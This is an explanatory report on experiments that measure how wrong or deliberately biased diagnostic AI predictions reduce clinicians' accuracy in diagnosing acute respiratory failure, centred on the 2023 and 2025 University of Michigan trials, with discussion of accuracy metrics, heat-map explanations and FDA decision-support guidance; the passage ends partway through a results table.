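# Physician accuracy when AI gives wrong advice in acute-care diagnostic cases

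## How an experiment with wrong AI advice measures its effect

A diagnostic decision support system is a computer program that uses data about a patient to help a clinician work out what is wrong. It may give a probability of pneumonia, a mark on an X-ray, or a list of possible diseases. Many recent systems use machine learning, which fits a statistical model to large numbers of past cases. All of these systems make mistakes, and a clinician may catch a mistake or accept it. Researchers have run a few experiments to measure how much diagnostic accuracy clinicians lose when the AI's advice is wrong.

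Most participants are hospitalists (physicians who look after inpatients), internists or emergency physicians, though some studies also include nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnose vignettes, which are short case descriptions often taken from real patients, while the AI gives advice that the researchers know is wrong. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a University of Michigan trial in which systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by about eleven percentage points. How serious that drop is depends on which diagnoses the researchers counted as correct and which accuracy figures they compared.

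### Acute respiratory failure and its causes

The Michigan experiments use patients with acute respiratory failure. *The diagnostic accuracy of pre-hospital assessment of acute respiratory failure* defines this as a condition in which heart or lung disease leaves too little oxygen in the blood, too much carbon dioxide, or both. Three of the most common causes are pneumonia, an infection of the lung; heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways with occasional flare-ups. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys shed fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for a COPD flare-up, so a wrong diagnosis usually leads to the wrong drug.

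The causes of acute breathlessness are hard to tell apart even without wrong AI advice. Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006), in *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, followed 514 patients aged 65 or over who came to a Paris emergency department short of breath. Heart failure can cause wheezing that resembles airway disease. Pneumonia in old people often comes without signs of infection and may appear as confusion or a fall. Experts who later reviewed the complete charts found that the emergency physicians had missed an important diagnosis in 20% of patients and had started inappropriate treatment in 32%. Of the patients who received inappropriate treatment, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the rest, though an observational study cannot show that the treatment caused the difference.

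The causes also overlap. Among the Paris patients, fluid on the lungs from heart failure occurred with a flare of chronic lung disease in 55 cases and with pneumonia in 38, and 47% of all the patients had several diagnoses. Overlap was less common among the 1,618 Michigan hospital patients whose data Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021) used to train a diagnostic model in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*. Of these, 10% had more than one of the three conditions, but the Michigan patients were younger, and the count left out every other cause, such as a clot in the lung. The figures also imply that nearly half of them had none of the three. A clinician facing such a case therefore has three separate yes-or-no questions to answer, with eight possible combinations.

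### Who decides what the right answer is

No single test settles the cause of respiratory failure, so researchers ask a panel of physicians to read the chart after the event. The Michigan reviewers had records from the whole hospital stay, including the history, examination, laboratory results, heart ultrasound, chest imaging and, most usefully, the patient's response to treatment. A clinician at the bedside on the first day has much less information. Each reviewer scored each of the three conditions from 1 (very likely a cause) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the scores and included a condition in the reference diagnosis if its average fell below 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. In a later experiment by the same group, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used at least four reviewers for each of the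 45 patients who became vignettes. A wrong-AI case is a case, or a single diagnosis within a case, on which the AI's output disagrees with the reference diagnosis.

Panels are fallible too. In the 2021 cohort two reviewers of the same chart agreed about pneumonia 78% of the time, about heart failure 79% and about COPD 94%. Part of that is luck, and Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, takes the luck out:

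kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three values were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.56. Kappa falls furthest below raw agreement for COPD because the disease was rare. Two reviewers who nearly always answer "no" will agree on most charts whatever is in them, and the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 86%. Jabbour and colleagues also labelled the same patients from billing codes and medication records instead of chart review, which raised the share labelled as having pneumonia from 31% to 40%, and the share labelled as having COPD from under 9% to 15%.

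Some of the AI's "errors" in these experiments are probably disputable, and a clinician who follows the AI on a case the panel misdiagnosed will be counted as misled. More reviewers per patient make this less likely. Comparing aided and unaided clinicians on the same cases still measures how far the AI moved them, but it is less certain whether they moved towards a mistake.

### Why researchers plant the errors

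A decent model is right most of the time, and clinicians will give a survey about twenty minutes, so an experiment can't rely on wrong advice turning up by chance. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the model made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and the researchers grouped together 28 that were nearly always wrong. Those 28 predictions involved 23 patients, and the model's other 41 predictions for the same patients were mostly right. The researchers showed every participant three of these 23 patients among six AI-assisted cases, because random selection would have left some participants with hardly any.

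Recruiting more people can solve the problem of scarcity, but not that of case difficulty. The AI and the physician see much the same X-rays and blood results, and both are likely to fail when these are ambiguous. If physicians do badly on the cases that the AI gets wrong, the AI may have misled them, or the cases may just be hard. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The physicians did well on one X-ray whether the advice was right or wrong. They did poorly on another either way, perhaps because overlapping ribs looked like a small growth.

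Assigning wrong advice at random separates its effect from the difficulty of the case. Gaube and colleagues had human experts write an accurate and an inaccurate version of the advice, then randomly chose, for each participant, which two of the eight cases would carry the inaccurate one. Hard X-rays were therefore no more likely than easy ones to come with bad advice. However, an invented mistake may be cruder or more convincing than a real one, and participants who meet bad advice in a quarter of cases may grow warier than users of a good commercial product would. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, grades findings from simulated reading experiments as "signals", one step below "demonstrated". That grade seems fair for the size of the effect in practice, but randomised planted errors give better evidence of whether wrong advice can lead clinicians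 away from a correct diagnosis at all than hospital records could.

### Three ways to state the loss

The studies report their results in three ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable. The first two require an unaided baseline, which is clinicians' accuracy when they see no AI output.

Same-case loss = unaided accuracy on the wrong-AI cases − AI-assisted accuracy on the same cases

Average-baseline loss = unaided accuracy on all cases − AI-assisted accuracy on the wrong-AI cases

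Correct-versus-wrong gap = accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI reads 100 cases and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and that clinicians score as follows.

| Cases | Unaided accuracy | AI-assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases the AI gets right | 75% | 85% |
| 20 cases the AI gets wrong | 55% | 45% |
| All 100 cases | 71% | 77% |

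The same-case loss is 55 − 45 = 10 points, the average-baseline loss is 71 − 45 = 26 points, and the correct-versus-wrong gap is 85 − 45 = 40 points. A journalist could truthfully put any of these figures in a headline, although they all come from the same clinicians and AI and the largest is four times the smallest.

The difference between the first two figures is pure difficulty. Clinicians without AI score 71% overall but only 55% on the 20 cases that defeat the AI, and this 16-point deficit has nothing to do with advice:

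average-baseline loss = same-case loss + (unaided accuracy on all cases − unaided accuracy on the wrong-AI cases)

If the clinicians in the example had ignored the AI completely, their same-case loss would be zero, but their average-baseline loss would still be 16 points. An average-baseline loss is trustworthy only if the researchers have reason to think the wrong-AI cases were about as hard as the others, for instance because they randomly chose which cases would get wrong advice.

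The 40-point gap is the sum of the 10 points by which correct advice helped, the 10 points by which wrong advice hurt, and the 20-point difference in difficulty between the two groups of cases (75 − 55). If each case carries correct advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, as it did for Gaube and colleagues, the difference in difficulty cancels out on average. The gap still combines the other two effects, so without an unaided baseline nobody can tell whether a large gap comes from correct advice helping physicians or wrong advice hurting them.

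The same-case loss is therefore the cleanest of the three measures, and it is the one the 2025 Michigan experiment reports. Its weakness is that a clinician cannot see the same case fresh twice, so the unaided and aided answers have to come mostly from different people, or from the same people at different times. Jabbour and colleagues gave every participant three unaided cases before the six with AI, and used a statistical model that accounts for differences in patient difficulty and clinician skill. Because the unaided cases always came first, the measured loss also includes any effect of tiredness or practice during the survey.

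None of the three shows whether the AI is worth using. In the invented example, the AI raises accuracy across all 100 cases from 71% to 77%, because its advice is right four times as often as it is wrong.

### Points, percent and kinds of error

A fall from 55% to 45% is a fall of 10 percentage points, or 18%, since 10 is 18% of 55. Medical writing often doesn't distinguish between the two. Patient Safety Learning gives the drop in the Michigan trial as "11.3%", but the drop was 11.3 percentage points. Gaube and colleagues write that radiologists performed "40.10% better" with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, wording that could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 50% to 90%.

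When a patient may have any, all or none of three diseases, a clinician can be right about some and wrong about others. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital physicians, reported that the 2023 trial defined accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. A clinician who correctly diagnoses pneumonia, correctly rules out heart failure and wrongly diagnoses COPD is therefore right two times out of three, even though the patient would receive a drug for a disease they don't have.

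Accuracy can also be high for a physician who rarely diagnoses a rare disease. In the 2021 Michigan cohort, a physician who never diagnosed COPD would have been right about it in more than 91% of patients. Two other rates reveal this pattern. The false positive rate is the share of patients without a condition whom the clinician judges to have it, and the false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the clinician judges not to have it. The physician who never diagnoses COPD has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%.

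The false negative and false positive rates can move in opposite directions while accuracy stays the same. If 40 of 100 patients have pneumonia, a clinician who misses 10 of the 40 and wrongly treats 15 of the other 60 makes 25 errors, and so does one who misses 16 and wrongly treats 9. Both are 75% accurate, but the first has a false negative rate of 25% and the second 40%. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. If so, the second clinician is less safe.

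### Automation bias, and the electrocardiogram studies

The effect of wrong advice on people is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The idea came from research on aviation and healthcare well before current AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction. An AI that gives a low score to a real pneumonia can lead to an omission error and so a false negative, while an AI that reports a pneumonia where there is none can lead to a commission error and a false positive.

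Even sensible reliance on a good AI adviser causes some loss of accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. An experiment that records only final answers cannot distinguish this loss from one caused by careless checking. In the earlier invented example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, so a clinician who always copied it would score 80% overall, compared with 71% for clinicians working alone and 77% for clinicians working with its help. That clinician would still show a same-case loss of 55 points.

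Physicians have been exposed to wrong machine readings for decades through electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, because software commonly prints its own interpretation on them. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 residents, physicians still in training, a brief case and one ECG. Some residents also received a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, while the others received no reading. The false reading made no significant difference to how residents interpreted the ECG (P = 0.62), but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who did not. A study that asked only for the diagnosis would have missed this difference. Everyone had the same ECG, so case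 difficulty cannot explain the 20-point gap, but a single ECG is a weak basis for a general estimate. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) did find harm to the diagnosis itself, with accuracy rising when the computer's single suggestion was correct and falling substantially when it was incorrect.

Records from ordinary practice also link wrong advice to physician errors, but they show less clearly that the advice caused them. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 patients, physicians left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants (drugs against blood clots) that they did not need. Nobody knows how many of those 36 cases the physicians would have misread without the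 software. *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) reports that a wrong automated reading multiplied the odds of a physician's misclassification by 32. This odds ratio cannot be converted into any of the three losses without the underlying accuracies. Some of the association may also come from tracings that are hard for both software and physicians to read.

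## Hospital clinicians given biased predictions for respiratory failure (Michigan, 2023)

In an experiment published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians sometimes had help from a reasonably accurate model and sometimes from a systematically biased one, which erred in the same direction for a whole group of patients. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the chest X-ray most affected the prediction. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered little or none of that loss.

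### The clinicians and the nine vignettes

The team ran the survey online between April 2022 and January 2023, in 13 US states. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could take part if they treated acute respiratory failure, unless they saw only outpatients. Participants had a median age of 34, and 57.7% were women. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a trade news report, adds that 31.6% had used a decision support tool before, and that 66.7% did not know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. It puts the number of participants at 572, presumably because it includes people who dropped out early. The team's count of 457 covers only those who were randomised and completed at least one vignette.

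The headline results pool physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. In a 2025 trial by the same group (Jabbour and colleagues), wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. If the 2023 participants reacted the same way, the physicians' accuracy fell by somewhat less than the pooled 11.3 points.

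Each clinician reviewed nine vignettes in a fixed sequence: two without AI, then six with AI predictions, then one with a hypothetical colleague's opinion. They assessed each patient separately for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. In the AI vignettes, the program scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. In three of these vignettes, all the scores came from the standard model. In the other three, the biased model scored one diagnosis and the standard model scored the other two.

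A participant therefore saw 18 scores, only 3 of them from a biased model, and did not know which kind of model had produced any of them. To most participants the AI must have seemed mostly reliable, with an occasional odd score. A faulty product in a hospital would look more like this than like a survey in which half the advice is plainly bad.

The standard model made mistakes too. An earlier model from the same group, which may not be the one used in the trial, gives an idea of what "reasonably accurate" means for these diagnoses. In a 2021 study, Jabbour and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Their model reached 0.79 for pneumonia, 0.83 for heart failure and 0.88 for COPD. In a separate comparison,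 it did about as well as a randomly selected physician reviewer on pneumonia and heart failure, and better on COPD. But at the cut-off where half of its positive pneumonia calls were right, it also flagged 40% of the patients who did not have pneumonia.

### Three planted biases

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biased models:

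- The pneumonia model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older.
- The heart failure model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity.
- The COPD model always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the team had applied a processing filter to the X-ray.

Each participant saw only one of the three biased models, either with or without heat maps, which made six groups. The registration confusingly describes the models as biased "against" pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, although each one over-predicts the disease in question.

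These models exaggerate a fault that can arise by accident. A neural network learns whatever features predict the diagnosis in its training cases, including ones no clinician would use, which researchers call shortcuts. For example, Wiens says that a model trained on a dataset in which women are underdiagnosed with heart failure could learn that being female means a lower risk.

The group had already produced shortcuts on purpose in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020). They first tested how well a network could identify patient characteristics from a chest X-ray alone. The AUROC was 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for a BMI of 30 or more. For age, it was 0.72 in their own patients (for being 63 or older) and at least 0.90 in two large public collections of X-rays.

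They then trained networks to diagnose heart failure on data in which the disease coincided perfectly with one attribute, such as sex, and tested them on patients for whom the two were unrelated. The network trained with sex as the shortcut had partly learned to recognise sex instead of heart failure, and its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on balanced data. The 2020 experiments also included a filter that smooths the image, because hospitals process their X-rays differently and a network can detect the difference. This work included earlier versions of all three attributes used in the 2023 trial (age, BMI and a filter).

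To bias the pneumonia predictions, the team trained a network to predict patients' age and presented its output to the clinicians as a pneumonia score, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The score was therefore tied to age, and a heat map of it would show the signs of age that the network had used.

A real product with a shortcut would probably be less extreme than the planted model. It might raise the pneumonia score of an 85-year-old while still responding to fluid or infection in the lung. That could make the bias less harmful in each case but also harder to notice. A clinician who used the planted model for a month might realise that every patient over 80 was getting the same answer, but three vignettes are too few for anyone to see the pattern.

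### Accuracy with the standard and biased models

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the true value could be given the data.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from the unaided baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
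| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

All four changes are statistically significant. The standard model's benefit without heat maps is barely significant and could be as small as half a percentage point. The harm from the biased model is much larger than that benefit. Clinicians were wrong 27.0% of the time without AI and 38.3% of the time with the biased model, an increase of about two-fifths.

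The trial is less precise than the number of clinicians suggests. If all 457 had completed both unaided vignettes, they would have made 2,742 judgements. With that many independent judgements, the interval around 73.0% would run from about 71.3% to 74.7%, but the published interval is nearly three times as wide. Answers from the same clinician resemble each other, as do answers about the same patient, so each additional answer adds less information than one from a new clinician about a new patient would.

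Tiredness can't explain much of the loss in accuracy, even though clinicians always saw the unaided vignettes first. In the same later part of the survey, the same clinicians were more accurate than at baseline when the standard model advised them. Their accuracy was 14.2 percentage points higher with the standard model than with the biased one without heat maps, and 13.5 points higher with them.

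The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel a model's benefit. Suppose a hospital's model helps with most patients as much as the standard model did, and harms the rest as much as the biased model did. The two effects balance when the share of patients affected by the bias is

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

With heat maps, the same calculation gives 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or 33%. Both results are uncertain because the intervals behind them are wide. But they show that a model biased only for a small group, say one patient in twenty, could raise average accuracy while doing real harm within that group, and an overall accuracy figure would not show the harm.

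### Why specificity fell

The Hospitalist reports that the drop in accuracy with the biased model came mainly from lower specificity, meaning a higher false positive rate.

The design of the biases made this result likely. A model that always predicts pneumonia in patients over 80 can be wrong only about those who don't have it. Clinicians who lean towards its advice will therefore wrongly diagnose pneumonia more often, and they may also catch a few more true cases.

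As an invented example, take 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. Unaided clinicians correctly identify 14 of the 20 and correctly clear 59 of the other 80, so they are right 73 times. With a model that always predicts the disease, they identify 16 of the 20 but clear only 46 of the 80, and are right 62 times. Sensitivity has risen from 70% to 80%, while specificity has fallen from 74% to 58%. Accuracy falls all the same, because it weights the two by how many patients each applies to:

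accuracy = (share with the disease × sensitivity) + (share without it × specificity)

The rarer a disease is, the more a loss of specificity lowers accuracy. In the 2021 Michigan cohort, 31% of patients had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD. At those rates, losing ten points of specificity lowers accuracy by about 7 points for pneumonia and 9 points for COPD. The trial's vignettes may have had a different mix, but the same principle applies whenever most patients lack the disease.

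The trial measured one kind of automation bias, commission errors, which on a ward would mean giving patients drugs they don't need. Because of the biases it planted, the trial could not test the opposite problem, in which a model gives falsely low scores to a group of patients, as in Wiens's example of women with heart failure. If a missed treatment does more harm than an unnecessary one, as the Michigan group has argued, the trial left out the more dangerous direction of bias.

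### What the 11.3 points count

The published drop of 11.3 points could be an average over all three diagnoses in the biased vignettes, or it could cover only the diagnosis for which the model was biased. If it is an average, it includes two diagnoses with standard scores, and the drop for the biased diagnosis is much greater than 11.3 points.

The registration suggests that accuracy was averaged over all three diagnoses. Syfrah, a second website that reproduces the registration, lists a primary outcome that counts all three assessments per vignette and a secondary outcome of accuracy for each diagnosis separately. However, Michigan first submitted the registration on 17 October 2023, more than eight months after the survey closed, so it does not prove what the team planned before seeing the data. It also does not state whether the comparison for the biased model leaves out the two unbiased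 diagnoses.

The size of the drop favours the other meaning. If all three diagnoses count, and clinicians did no better or worse than usual on the two unbiased ones, then the whole loss fell on the third:

3 × 11.3 = 34 points

If the standard scores still raised accuracy by 2.9 points on each of the other two diagnoses, the loss on the biased diagnosis would be about 40 points. If every clinician had always followed the biased score, they would have been right only about the patients who had the disease, or roughly 20% on average if the vignettes resembled the 2021 cohort. That would be a drop of about 53 points from 73%. A loss of 34 to 40 points would be around two-thirds to three-quarters of that drop, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 trial, in which predictions that were nearly always wrong lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points on the affected decisions.

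It isn't impossible, though, because the biased models in the 2023 study always gave a high likelihood, while some of the wrong predictions in the 2025 study may have been close to the cutoff and less persuasive. The trial's registration and published summary don't show which meaning is correct, so anyone comparing the 11.3 points with a figure from another study should allow for both.

It is also unclear how often the biased predictions were correct, as the registration gives no rate. Some patients over 80 do have pneumonia, and for them the biased model gave good advice. At the 2021 cohort's rates, about a fifth of the biased predictions would have been correct overall. This is a rough estimate, because rates among very old or obese patients could differ from those in the whole cohort.

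If a fifth of the biased predictions were right, the average loss understates the harm done by the wrong ones. If the 11.3-point loss covers only the biased diagnosis, and the correct predictions neither helped nor hurt, then the wrong predictions lowered accuracy by an average of about 14 points (11.3 / 0.8). If the correct predictions helped, the wrong ones did even more harm. The trial therefore tests relying on a biased model, which is slightly different from receiving wrong advice.

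The 11.3-point drop in accuracy could also overstate the same-case loss, because the 73.0% comes from the two unaided vignettes and the 61.7% from three later ones. The researchers randomly assigned vignettes to participants, and the drop is a good estimate if the same patients appeared equally often with and without AI. But the pneumonia bias took effect only in patients aged 80 or older, and the heart failure bias only in obese patients. Ray and colleagues' Paris study showed how easily physicians misdiagnose breathless old people even without an AI. If such patients were more common in the biased vignettes than in the unaided ones, part of the drop reflects harder cases, as in an average-baseline loss. This is less of a concern for the COPD bias, because researchers can apply a filter to anyone's X-ray.

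### Heat maps that highlighted bone

The team's registered hypothesis was that biased models would make clinicians less accurate and that image-based explanations, in the form of heat maps, would let them partly recover. A physician who sees that a pneumonia score depends on the patient's collarbones should stop trusting the score.

The maps came from a common method called Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. In its last stages, an image network represents the X-ray as a stack of small grids, each recording where some visual pattern appears. The type of network the group used in 2020 has 1,024 of these grids. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the prediction depends on each grid, adds the grids together, giving the most influential ones the most weight, and enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray. The bright areas contributed most to the score, but the map doesn't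 show which patterns the network detected there, so the clinician has to guess.

Participants in the heat-map groups saw a map only when a diagnosis scored above 50. Biased scores were always high, so they always came with a map. Low scores from the standard model had no map, so the trial tested explanations only for positive predictions.

The University of Michigan has published two of the images. In one, from the standard model, the highlighted area covers the left lung of a patient with pneumonia. The other, from the model that predicted age, highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed this patient with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the faulty maps, which it considered obvious because the model was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease.

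The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The estimated improvement was 2.3 points (the rounded losses differ by 2.2), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That estimate means the heat maps removed about a fifth of the loss, but across the interval they could have done anything from making it about a quarter larger to removing almost two-thirds of it.

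Jabbour described the heat maps as having "seemingly no effect" on overreliance, and the university wrote that they did not help clinicians recover. Both statements are stronger than the confidence interval supports, since a moderate benefit remains possible. Given the trial's precision, the true effect would have had to be about 7 points for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a 2.3-point effect as reliably would have required roughly nine times as many clinicians, or more than 4,000.

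The trial shows that heat maps did not fully protect clinicians from the biased model. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians who saw the model with heat maps were 4.9 points below the unaided baseline. A hospital could not count on heat maps to make a seriously biased model safe.

It is also doubtful that the small improvement, if real, came from clinicians noticing the bias. Heat maps raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with the standard model, which had no planted bias, and by 2.3 points with the biased one. If the maps had helped clinicians notice the bias, most of the benefit should have appeared with the biased model, but the two figures are too close and too uncertain to show that it did. Perhaps the maps led clinicians to look at the X-ray a little longer, whatever the model's score.

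The highlighted bones may have failed to deter clinicians for several reasons. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by demographics, so they may not have known what a highlighted collarbone implied. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". Someone who has never used a heat map might also decide that the map is inaccurate but the score is still sound. The trial can't separate these possibilities, and its reported results do not compare clinicians who knew about bias with those who didn't. Other experiments have tested different kinds of explanation, including written ones.

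### How the researchers and the editorial read the results

According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI, although they can help people understand its limitations. Jabbour mainly recommended that developers validate models carefully and find biased behaviour before anyone uses them on patients. This recommendation follows from the result whichever meaning of the 11.3 points is correct, because some loss of accuracy remained even with heat maps that the team thought obvious.

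The researchers also listed limitations. A web survey differs from a clinical setting, and the participants were younger than average. They were also clinicians who make treatment decisions, and other specialists might have understood the heat maps better. Radiologists are a likely example because they work with images all day.

JAMA published the trial with an editorial by Khera, Simon and Ross (2023), *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*. In the passages AuntMinnieEurope quotes, they call the results concerning and expect the time pressure of ordinary practice to worsen errors from automation bias. They add that deferring to a model can benefit patients for whom the model performs well and harm those for whom it performs badly. Consistent with this, clinicians' accuracy in the trial rose slightly with the standard model and fell by a larger amount with the biased one.

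The prediction about time pressure is reasonable, but the trial did not test it. The survey differed from a hospital in ways that could push the result in either direction. A clinician on a busy ward has less time to question a score, but can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and has a stronger reason to be careful than someone answering questions about a past patient. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the trial, called for research on training clinicians to recognise what AI can and can't do, and on continuous quality checks once a system is in use.

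### The FDA guidance on explaining recommendations

The trial was partly a response to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA issued final guidance on how it interprets this exemption in 2022, the year the Michigan survey began, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington. The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026 to replace one that was three weeks old. The current guidance is not legally binding.

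To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain other signals such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

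The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgement and catch the software's mistakes. The Michigan team set out to test that assumption. The FDA explicitly links the criterion to automation bias, which it considers stronger when a decision is urgent. Clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are also unlikely to have time for an independent review, so the FDA does not accept that software for those decisions can meet the criterion.

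A product like the Michigan model would not qualify for the exemption because it analyses chest X-rays, so it fails the first criterion however good its explanations are. The FDA would regulate it as a device. It would probably fail the fourth criterion too, because many decisions about acute respiratory failure are urgent. The trial's results are therefore only indirectly relevant to the exemption, as evidence about how clinicians use explanations in general.

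Heat maps also provide only a small part of what the FDA recommends. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language explanation of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and a description of the data so that professionals can judge whether it represents their own patients. It also recommends reporting the results of validation studies, including any patient groups in whom performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. According to the guidance, seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient also helps professionals, and this is the information a heat map comes closest to providing.

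The recommendation about groups of patients is the most relevant to the planted biases. A warning that nobody had validated the pneumonia score in people over 80 would have given clinicians a direct reason to discount it for an 85-year-old, without having to interpret a bright patch on a collarbone. The trial randomised only the heat maps, so its results don't show whether such a written warning would have protected clinicians.

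## Wrong predictions shown or withheld in similar cases (Michigan, 2025)

The biases built into the 2023 trial were extreme, and all of them exaggerated how likely a disease was. For a second experiment, released in August 2025, Jabbour and colleagues used real mistakes made by a model they had trained to diagnose respiratory failure as accurately as possible. They also tested a remedy called selective prediction, in which the AI withholds some predictions and notifies the user when it does.

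Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 63% to 53%, and withholding those predictions brought it back to 62%. Treatment accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and recovered only to 55% when the AI withheld them, mainly because clinicians then left more patients untreated. An earlier version of the paper gives slightly different figures (66%, 56% and 64% for diagnosis), which still circulate.

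### The patients, the model and the two groups

The researchers chose the 45 patients from 121 people admitted consecutively to their own hospital with acute respiratory failure between August and November 2017. They selected cases to match the difficulty of the larger group and the disease frequencies in national reports. Each vignette contained a shortened history and physical examination, laboratory results and the chest X-ray. Fifteen internists tested drafts until they agreed that the vignettes had enough information to make a diagnosis.

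The model averaged two predictions, one from the X-ray and one from the patient's clinical data. For each disease, the team set a cut-off at which the model would flag as many patients as actually had it. They then rescaled the output so that clinicians always saw the cut-off as 50 on a 0-to-100 scale. A score of 60 for COPD meant that the model's output was above the COPD cut-off, not that the patient had a 60% chance of COPD.

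The participants were 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine, with a median of five years in practice. They received a $50 gift card for a survey that took about 20 minutes. The team excluded 13 further responses from people who had finished unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see only the correct ones. Both groups diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. For each patient, clinicians rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, chose treatments, and said how difficult the case was. A likelihood rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. A treatment decision counted as correct if it matched the review panel's diagnosis, so clinicians were expected to give antibiotics to patients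 with pneumonia but not to the others.

The team compared the model's 135 predictions with the panel's answers and identified 28 as bad. Each clinician saw 18 predictions across the six AI cases, and an average of 3.7 were bad. This is about one in five, close to the model's rate of bad predictions across all 45 patients, so the survey did not make the AI look much worse than it was.

Clinicians also assessed the same 28 diagnoses without AI, so the experiment can measure the loss in accuracy on the same cases. This is the main strength of its design. The 28 diagnoses were harder than the other 107, with clinicians without AI getting 63% of them right, compared with 80% of the others.

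Because of a fault in the survey software, some participants saw the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it. The researchers repeated the analysis without the second viewings and found no effect on the results.

### Accuracy on the 28 wrong predictions

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome on the wrong predictions | Unaided | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
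| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% (49 to 76) | 53% (39 to 67) | 62% (47 to 74) |
| Diagnostic false positive rate | 28% (14 to 47) | 44% (25 to 65) | 21% (10 to 39) |
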